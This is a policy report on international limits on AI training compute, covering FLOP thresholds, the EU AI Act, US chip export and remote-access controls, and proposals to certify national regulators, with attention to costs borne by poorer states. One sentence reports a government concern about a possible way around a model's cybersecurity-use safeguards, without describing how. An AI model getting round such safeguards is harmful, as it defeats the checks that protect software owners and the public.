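# International Limits on AI Training Compute and Who Bears the Cost of Compliance

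## Training compute, thresholds and the costs a rule places on a state

International limits on AI training compute are rules, agreed between states, on the computing power that developers use to train the most capable AI models. Some rules would cap the size of a training run. Others would allow the run but require the developer to report it, test the resulting model or admit inspectors. No multilateral agreement of either kind existed in early December 2026, although treaties and international agencies have been proposed. Some domestic laws have effects abroad, including the European Union's extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

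A low-capacity state, meaning one with few technical specialists, a small regulatory administration and little money for either, is unlikely to host a training run large enough for an international compute limit to cover. It might still have to pass the law, staff an office, admit inspectors or go without chips. How many of these burdens it would bear depends on the design of the rule, but all the designs start from the same unit of measurement.

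### Counting operations

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusts the numerical values (parameters) that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Manufacturers rate chips by speed, in operations per second, whereas training compute is an amount, which Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare to the distance a car has travelled in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The Nvidia A100, an AI chip launched in 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

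For language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). Active parameters are those the model uses on any given piece of text, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers choose N and D before training begins, so they can estimate the compute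 in advance.

Converting operations into a number of chips requires one more assumption, about how fast each chip runs in practice. The Nvidia H100, launched in 2023, has a rated peak near 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The conversion below assumes about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip.

| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
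|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 289 days | 29 days |

Ten thousand chips is no longer a large number for the leading firms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to the computing power of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, counting AI chips of any make. A single training run that used all of this computing power at once, which is unrealistic, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four hours.

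### Why regulators count compute

Computing power is easier for a government to control than anything else that goes into an AI model. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated in very few firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits Nvidia with over 60 per cent of total AI compute and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC with making almost every leading AI chip, while the Dutch company ASML has been the only producer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A rule that binds these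 few companies therefore reaches nearly every buyer in the world.

Several of the nineteen researchers behind the report worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues, who summarise it, call suspicion on that ground healthy. The physical facts about compute are the same whoever states them, but although developers can quantify the compute they use, regulators so far have to take the figures on trust. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU, American and British arrangements and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures from developers and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

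### A first filter and its weakening

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Heim and Koessler, who defend such thresholds, call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that shows regulators which potentially dangerous models are coming and makes firms spend money on understanding them. They think tests of a model's capabilities should determine which safeguards it finally needs. The filter errs in both directions. Some very large models may be harmless, while AlphaFold 2 predicts protein folding better than any human despite taking fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

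The filter is still attractive because it affects few developers. Training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year.

The main objection is that developers now spend much of their compute on work that a threshold does not count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute, the operations spent on the first long pass through the data, as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, has grown in relative importance, and so has "test-time" or inference compute, the operations spent each time somebody runs the finished model.

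*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) quantifies the second of these. Research on the trade-off suggested that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Ord's rule of thumb counts each tenfold increase in inference as about a fivefold increase in pre-training (10^0.7). If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute on a problem, the exponent rises from 24 to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A training threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would not cover this model, because its training used only 10^24.

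Ord notes limits to this calculation. Many techniques of the time stopped improving long before compute reached such multiples, although developers were quickly extending that range. The gains are also uneven, and largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The obvious fix is to count inference compute in the threshold as well, but the law would then depend on how somebody uses a model, giving up the convenience of a threshold based on the model alone.

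According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and half for research and development, which had taken a larger share the year before. That alone does not prove Ord right, since a firm with around a billion users needs a great deal of inference compute even if each answer takes little. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models, so the runs that a threshold chiefly measures used a minority of the firm's compute.

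Defenders of compute thresholds rightly reply that a first filter has to work early. Training compute can be estimated before the run starts, whereas capability tests need a model and a count of users needs a released product. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for thresholds that would trigger a pause in development, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" and would let regulators revise the threshold quickly, using capability tests to recalibrate it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing threshold rules do not address inference, but still supports them as a useful pre-screen that is not sufficient alone. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. That reason is weaker now if *Frontier AI Auditing*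 is right about reinforcement learning.

The reply defends compute as a filter, so it also supports reporting requirements much better than caps, which need further justification. A threshold's mistakes lead to some unnecessary paperwork and some missed models when it triggers a report, but they forbid harmless work and permit dangerous work when it triggers a ban. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary restrictions based on compute only if regulators can lift those that prove unnecessary.

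### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives the latest estimates, based on customs records and Chinese production data. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. An Epoch AI count from May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent, but it covered large clusters of chips rather than imports, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared to show a trend.

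Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The total is growing fast, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Based on announced plans, the Federal Reserve (2026) expected the United States to keep its lead while several economies in Asia and the Middle East expanded their computing capacity.

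The location of chips does not determine who uses them. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many large systems are available remotely, so a developer in Nairobi can rent machines in Virginia if the provider and American law allow it. Location does determine whose police and courts can reach the machines, and *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, starts from this point. A state that hosts training chips can require an audit before a training run begins on its soil, while a state that hosts none has to ask another government to require one.

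Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census, as of October 2023, of the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies let customers rent AI chips. Only 39 countries had any cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres) belonging to these companies, and only 30 had one with AI chips of the types in the census. China and the United States hosted 49 of the 101 regions so equipped. The researchers sorted the rest of the world into three groups:

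- The Compute North is 15 countries with at least some A100s or H100s, the chips suited to training. All except India belong to the Global North.
- The Compute South is 13 countries with nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, adequate for running finished models but slow for training them. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are here, and so is Switzerland.
- The Compute Desert is everyone else, with no public cloud AI compute at all.

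The researchers say the Desert contains all low-income and lower-middle-income countries. That cannot be quite right under the World Bank's classification, which put India, a country outside the Desert, in the lower-middle-income group, but poorer countries clearly tend to fall in the Desert.

The categories are more useful than the lists of countries in them, because the census is three years old and recorded which chips a region offered but not how many. It also left out private clusters, government machines and Google's own chips. These rules put Finland in the Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AI chips. A rich country in the Desert can build compute or negotiate for it, as Finland did. A poor country has few such options, and for it a treaty on training compute would govern machines almost all located in other countries.

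### Four costs and who ends up paying them

The compliance burden of a rule is everything a state or firm gives up because of it. It has four parts.

Administrative costs come from passing laws, staffing a regulator and filing reports. Norway, for instance, requires data centre operators to register with the government and describe their capabilities and workloads. Officials have to draft the law, keep the register and understand what operators submit, and most of this work stays the same however many operators register.

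Inspection cost covers monitoring equipment, access for inspectors and the exposure of secrets. The cheapest way to monitor a computing site is to read its electricity meter, but Ansari's hardware study notes that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A state whose only large computer forecasts the weather might therefore have to open its job records to foreign inspectors to show that it is not training AI.

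Access cost is the value of the chips, models or research that a state can no longer obtain or carry out. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues made their census, American export controls barred the sale of H100s to China, and no cloud region in mainland China offered them. Countries without training chips could instead lose access to small, freely downloadable models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that these models are among the few ways for states that cannot train a model to build their own AI capacity, and that restricting them would make those states more dependent on foreign providers. Current training thresholds mostly do not affect small models, so this loss would come from stricter rules on access.

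Penalty cost is the loss from sanctions, blacklisting or lost trade when others judge a state non-compliant. It differs from access cost, which a state can bear even if it follows every rule, because the rule itself restricts what anyone may sell to it. Russia and Iran, both under Western sanctions, hosted no AI compute from any of the six cloud companies. Those sanctions were unrelated to compute rules, and most unsanctioned countries hosted none either, so the example illustrates the kind of loss a penalty can bring but doesn't show how large it would be.

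The law may impose each of these costs on one party while another ends up bearing it. Economists make the same distinction for taxes. A shop hands over the sales tax, but its customers may pay most of it through higher prices. Under the chip controls, the exporter has the legal duty not to ship without permission, but a Chinese cloud company goes without the chips.

A compute threshold places the cost of compliance on the developer, which can pass it on to its users. If compliance costs a firm 10 million dollars a year and the firm has a billion users, an even split comes to one cent per user per year, whether the user lives in Lagos or London. If the rule instead stops the firm from building a model, the loss does not show up in prices, and it falls on whoever would have gained most from the model.

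Governments would also bear costs under a treaty. A state that hosts large developers can recover the cost of its regulator through fees on them, but a state in the Compute Desert has no such firms and must rely on its own treasury or a donor.

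## The EU threshold and US chip licences, which already reach across borders

The European Union and the United States both apply AI rules outside their own territory without needing the consent of the countries affected. Under EU law, a developer that offers a large enough model to Europeans has legal duties wherever the training took place. US law applies to chips wherever they go, and since November 2026 it has also applied to the computing power that foreign data centres rent out. Neither law caps the size of a training run. They burden quite different parties, so they give an early indication of how a compute rule affects countries that train no large models.

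### Duties above 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and systemic risk is roughly the risk that the most capable of them will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's recitals count all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This count is broader than the pre-training figure that Heim and Koessler recommended. It should include reinforcement learning, but not the inference compute that users consume later.

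Developers can contest the presumption. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a run will meet it. When they do, they may argue that the model lacks the capabilities that justify the extra duties. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also use evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users to put a model below the threshold in the class, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. If the threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can change it by secondary legislation.

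Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open models are exempt from some of these duties unless they carry systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models and their hardware, but they do not need permission to train or release them.

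Article 2 extends these duties to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its offices. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. The Act therefore covers a model that a firm trains in Virginia and sells in Paris, but not one that it sells only in Lagos.

For countries without training clusters, the treatment of modified models matters more than the threshold, because adapting existing models is the work their firms can afford. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. A firm in Nairobi that adapted an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sold the result in Europe would take on the systemic-risk duties only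 if it used more than 10^25 FLOP of its own. Fine-tuning at the 1 per cent that Heim and Koessler considered usual would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the amount that would trigger those duties. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the guidelines substitute a third of the EU threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

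The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a firm up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

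The cost falls first on a few large firms, most of them American or Chinese, and on the EU budget, which pays for the Commission's AI Office. No foreign government has to pass a law, staff a regulator or admit an inspector. The Act affects people outside Europe through the price and availability of models. The effect on price is probably small, because large developers can spread the cost over many users. The effect on availability is less certain. If the systemic-risk duties led a developer not to release a large open model, a firm in Accra that would have downloaded it would lose access, even though the Act places no duty on anyone in Ghana. The same firm might also benefit from safety tests it did not pay for. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell which of these effects is larger.

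### The Diffusion framework, step by step

American export controls place far more of the burden on other countries. The most systematic version was the AI Diffusion framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued it in January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended. The framework was never enforced, but it quantified what each country could buy and what a government could gain by cooperating.

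The framework sorted countries into three groups. It exempted 18 allies, including Japan, France and Australia, and capped purchases by about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It barred exports to the third group, adversaries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set the cap for each country in the middle group at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual chips for training AI). BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned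 its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

Companies could also avoid the national cap by qualifying as "validated end users". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), applicants had to meet requirements on ownership, personnel, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Their chips then counted against a separate company allowance or against no allowance at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* lists the allowances for both kinds of validated company.

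| Buyer in a middle-group country | Chips available | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| University or other small buyer | About 1,700 a year | None beyond a simple notification |
| Company without special status | A share of the national 50,000 | A licence |
| The same company, if its government has signed an arrangement | A share of 100,000 | A licence, and the government's assurances |
| "National" validated company, with headquarters outside the allied group | Up to 320,000 over two years in one country | The security standards |
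| "Universal" validated company, with headquarters in the United States or a close ally | No fixed number | The security standards and limits on location |

The location limits required American companies in the last row to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. They could place no more than 7 per cent in any one other country.

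The caps gave a country starting from nothing substantial room. Assuming, as before, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six days and 10^26 in 58 days. But BIS declined to specify allocations for later years, so a government planning a data-centre industry could not know whether its cap would keep up with the compute used to train frontier models.

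The framework also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This requirement depended on training compute rather than the number of chips.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI diffusion framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Chip firms and allied governments had protested the framework. The formal rescission came eighteen months later.

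### What Malaysia would have owed

Malaysia was in the middle group. It has no developer of frontier models, but it has a large data-centre industry, much of it in the state of Johor, near Singapore. The framework would have placed no legal duty on the Malaysian government. If the government had done nothing, local and foreign companies without special status would have shared the 50,000 chips.

To double its cap, Malaysia would have had to negotiate with Washington, bring its export law into line with American law, and find officials able to trace servers after they cleared customs. The state would have borne these administrative costs, though they were formally optional. A Malaysian data-centre company that wanted its own allowance would have borne the cost of inspection, because it would have had to open its ownership, staffing and suppliers to American review.

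The access cost is harder to estimate. At an assumed 30,000 dollars a chip, the 50,000 chips allowed under the national cap would cost 1.5 billion dollars. According to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, Malaysia has approved about 95 billion dollars of data-centre investment since 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of that investment goes into buildings, power and ordinary cloud services, but the cap would probably have constrained Malaysian companies substantially. It would have constrained American companies much less, because a cloud company with a million advanced chips could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia under the 7 per cent limit, more than the whole national cap.

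Kenya was also in the middle group, but the cap would hardly have affected it because the exception for small orders would have covered most of what its universities and firms could afford. The framework would thus have restricted access mainly for middle-income countries with money and electricity for data centres. Poorer countries would have lost the option of growing past the cap later, but that option has little value to a government that cannot yet power one large site.

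Malaysia later took on some of the administrative work without any framework. From 14 July 2025 it required a permit for every export or transit of high-performance American AI chips, which Mondaq's *Post-Recission* interprets as a bid to remain a trusted hub. The Vanguard USA reports in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Within days BIS named Malaysia as one of five countries with a heightened risk of diversion, in which chips are passed on to buyers whom American law excludes. Malaysia bore the cost of its permit system without any promise of benefits, whereas the Diffusion framework had at least published what a cooperating government would get in return.

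### The licences of late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the Diffusion framework and replaced it with two new controls.

The more novel control covers rented computing power. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Twelve million TPP is the rated power of about 750 H100s. On the same assumption as before, a cluster of that size would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the control starts well below the scale at which anyone trains a frontier model. Systems that only recommend products or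 content are exempt.

The duty falls on both exporters and data centres, but American exporters can pass much of the work to data centres abroad. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that the exporter must obtain information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and that if the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS will presume the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A small operator in Jakarta therefore has to investigate who owns and controls its customers, or risk losing its supplier. Data centres that already serve restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

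It isn't settled whether BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

The other control, US chip licensing, depends on where the chips are going. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can still ship chips to their own sites in these five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports.

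BIS also threatens governments directly. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This is a penalty cost in the sense used here, and it is a particular risk for low-capacity states, because US officials could mistake a government that lacks the staff to trace re-exported servers for one that tolerates the trade.

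The list of embargoed countries causes a different problem because it includes some of the poorest countries in the world. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Haiti among them. The United States listed these countries under an arms policy, not because of anything they had done with AI. A company in Kinshasa now faces the same limit on rented computing power as one in Beijing. Few companies in such poor countries could afford 750 H100s, so the loss is small for now, but a compute rule that reuses an older blacklist can also restrict the poor states on it.

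Richer states have been able to negotiate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The November 2026 rules keep a licence requirement for the Emirates but exempt transactions that involve only pre-approved companies. A January 2026 rule (govinfo, 2026) requires exporters seeking to sell Nvidia's H200 to China to certify, among other things, that supply in the United States is sufficient and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Governments could look up their caps under the Diffusion framework, but the terms now depend much more on what each buyer can offer, and a low-capacity state has little to bargain with.

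### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

In June 2026 the American government used the body of law behind its chip controls to cut off access to finished models.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter directing Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop providing its two most capable systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company's account that the order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", and an American official confirmed that the department had sent the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody, and LBC (2026) quotes its statement that it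 had to disable them "abruptly". Amazon's cloud service removed them for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the government's action as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

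Foreign users lost access without notice, and compliance could not have prevented this because the order was based on nationality. Allies were not exempt, so a hospital in Germany lost the models at the same moment as one in Ghana. The loss was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working. Most customers, including Americans, had to use the company's second-best system for nineteen days.

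The suspension changed the risk that foreign governments have to plan for. It set a precedent for a ministry that builds a service on a model hosted in the United States to lose access overnight, through a decision it can neither foresee nor appeal. A model whose weights the ministry had already downloaded would keep running. This gives some support to Gomes's argument that open models matter most to states that cannot train their own.

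### Protection or dependence

BIS defends the November controls by arguing that companies in rival states could use advanced AI to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Critics reply that such controls keep the rest of the world dependent on American suppliers. The two claims could both be true, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

There is fairly good evidence that American computing power reaches Chinese developers through other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access would supply about 24 per cent of China's total computing capacity by the end of 2026, with roughly three-quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia (Deutsche Welle, carried by UA.News in *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*). Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White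 House, told the Hindustan Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). Fedasiuk favours the new controls, but he could give only tentative reasons for including Brazil, which he called the outlier. Renting was largely lawful until November, so it shows that the chip controls had a gap but does not show that the five governments were helping anyone to break the law.

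There is much less evidence that the controls prevent harm. If Moonshot could train a leading model on rented American chips, the earlier controls did not prevent it, and the new ones have been in force for only about two weeks. The conditional sales of H200s to China are also hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese access to such chips is a grave danger, although a government might reasonably hold back the best chips and sell older ones. In January 2025, Nvidia argued that the Diffusion framework would do nothing for American security (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025), but it sells the chips, so its opinion needs independent support.

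As for dependence, the American government openly wants the world to use its technology. The White House fact sheet on the Diffusion framework, which ML Strategies quotes, called it essential that the world's AI should run "on American rails". That establishes a motive, but most governments want their own industries to sell abroad, so the design of the rules is better evidence. Under the Diffusion framework, a Malaysian company would have faced a fixed limit that an American one did not, even if both met the same security standards. The November rule goes further, because it exempts American companies from the new country licences, while a Malaysian company can only apply case by case.

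Its effects in Southeast Asia should follow the same pattern. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule would hurt telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips more than it would hurt firms renting from an American cloud provider. He expected delays of months for new projects involving companies with Chinese links. Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to NextShark, so investors evidently expected a loss. We cannot tell from share prices how much of that loss will reach Malaysian workers or taxpayers, or whether anyone will give up their own chips and rent from an American firm.

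Existing American dominance does not prove the charge either. The largest American owners increased their share of the world's AI compute during 2024 and 2025, but BIS never enforced the Diffusion framework and the November rule came later, so neither can have caused the rise.

The exemption for American companies also has a security rationale, because American courts can compel an American company to hand over its records and can punish its managers, wherever its servers are. They have less power over a Malaysian company. But if the aim is reliable information about who uses the chips, a foreign company could provide it by filing the same reports and admitting inspectors. Opening the exemption to any company on those terms would preserve most of the security benefit and remove much of the basis for the charge of dependence. Some proposals for a treaty on chip sales develop this idea. The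 validated end-user programme, which BIS abolished in November, was a partial version of it.

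## Certified national regulators as the condition for buying chips

The November rule treats a data centre in Johor differently if its owner has an American parent. Several researchers have proposed an international system based on the quality of the host country's regulation instead of the owner's nationality. An international body would examine each state's AI regulator and certify the states that met a common standard. Firms in uncertified states would lose access to advanced chips, foreign markets or both.

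Advocates call this jurisdictional certification because the body examines a jurisdiction (a state and its legal system) rather than individual firms. Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each state oversees its airlines. If American officials find that a country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop its airlines from flying to the United States.

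### An AI organisation and a chip agreement

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version of this proposal. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would write minimum standards for frontier models, AI firms and data centres, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Each state would keep the power to license and punish its own firms, and the IAIO could only grant or withhold a state's certificate. IAIO members would use their own trade laws to bar AI products from uncertified states, and could also bar chip sales to those states.

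Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes two versions of enforcement. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a state cannot get a certificate until it has written the restrictions into its own law. States are usually reluctant to punish one another because they lose trade when they do. Under the strong version, a government would have to change its law to avoid punishing another state, and would risk losing its own certificate. This makes the regime harder to undermine, but it also adds work for every small member. Even in a country that exports no AI, customs officers would have to find out where the AI in imported products came from.

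The proposal contains two versions of the import rule. One bans products whose supply chains involve any uncertified jurisdiction. The other requires only that developers trained the AI in a certified one. If Rwanda had no certificate, a software firm in Kigali that builds on an American model would pass the second test but could fail the first, because Rwanda is part of the supply chain. Whether a state with no data centres needs a certificate therefore depends on which version applies.

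Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge models his proposal on nuclear control in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would set standards, spread access to AI and monitor compliance. It would monitor firms and data centres itself, remotely at first and perhaps later through inspections, whereas the IAIO would mainly monitor regulators. The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could buy them again once it complied.

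Belfield gives two reasons why this penalty would work. A state could not prepare for exclusion by stockpiling chips, because new generations arrive so quickly that the stockpile would soon lose its value. The agreement also needs few participants, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", states that would attract developers with weak regulation as tax havens attract money with low taxes. He predicts such havens but has not observed any. Moonshot's reported use of servers in Thailand shows that developers will cross borders for chips, but not that they would do so to escape safety rules.

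The states that own the technology would have most of the influence under either proposal. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes states with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society. They also think powerful states may stay out without extra influence, which could come from votes weighted by GDP, permanent seats or decision by consensus. One precedent is the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves places for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

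The IAIO would not need a treaty. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack expect that a few major players could start it and that their trade rules would then push others to join. That is faster than a global negotiation, but the later a state joined, the more of the standards would already be written. Belfield proposes no voting rules. He thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely. Under the chip agreement, the supplier governments could stop exports without anyone else's consent.

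### What a certified state must have

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards. To meet it, a state would need:

- a law requiring licences for frontier models above a compute threshold (their example is 10^24 FLOP), for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips;
- a licensing office that receives a developer's plans before training begins and controls how the finished model reaches users;
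- technical staff who can judge a risk assessment and check that a training run took place on the hardware the developer declared;
- reports from data centres on every AI chip they buy and on customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes;
- penalties for firms that break the rules, and preferably a liability law for the harm they cause.

The certifiers would also judge whether the system worked in practice, because a government could copy a neighbour's law in a few months but would still need its own staff.

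The two thresholds are consistent, because 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10^24 operations at the chip speed assumed earlier. But both are low by the standards of late 2026. The compute threshold is a tenth of the EU's, and at an assumed $30,000 a chip, a data centre would need a licence once it held about $30 million worth of chips. Trager and colleagues offered the figures as examples in 2023 and expected regulators to adjust the compute threshold. If nobody raised the data-centre threshold, the rules would cover many countries that will never train a frontier model.

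If the smallest workable licensing office has 15 people and costs 1.5 million dollars a year, a country with one data centre of 1,200 chips would pay 1,250 dollars per chip per year, about 4 per cent of the purchase price. The United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, so an American office with a hundred times the budget would cost about 10 dollars per chip per year. The salaries are guesses, but the gap would remain even if they were quite different, because most of the cost is fixed.

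Fees would not solve the problem. If the government charged its only operator $1,250 a chip, the operator might move to a larger country where the fee was $10. The regulator would also find it hard to keep staff, since data centres and AI firms want to hire people who can check a training run.

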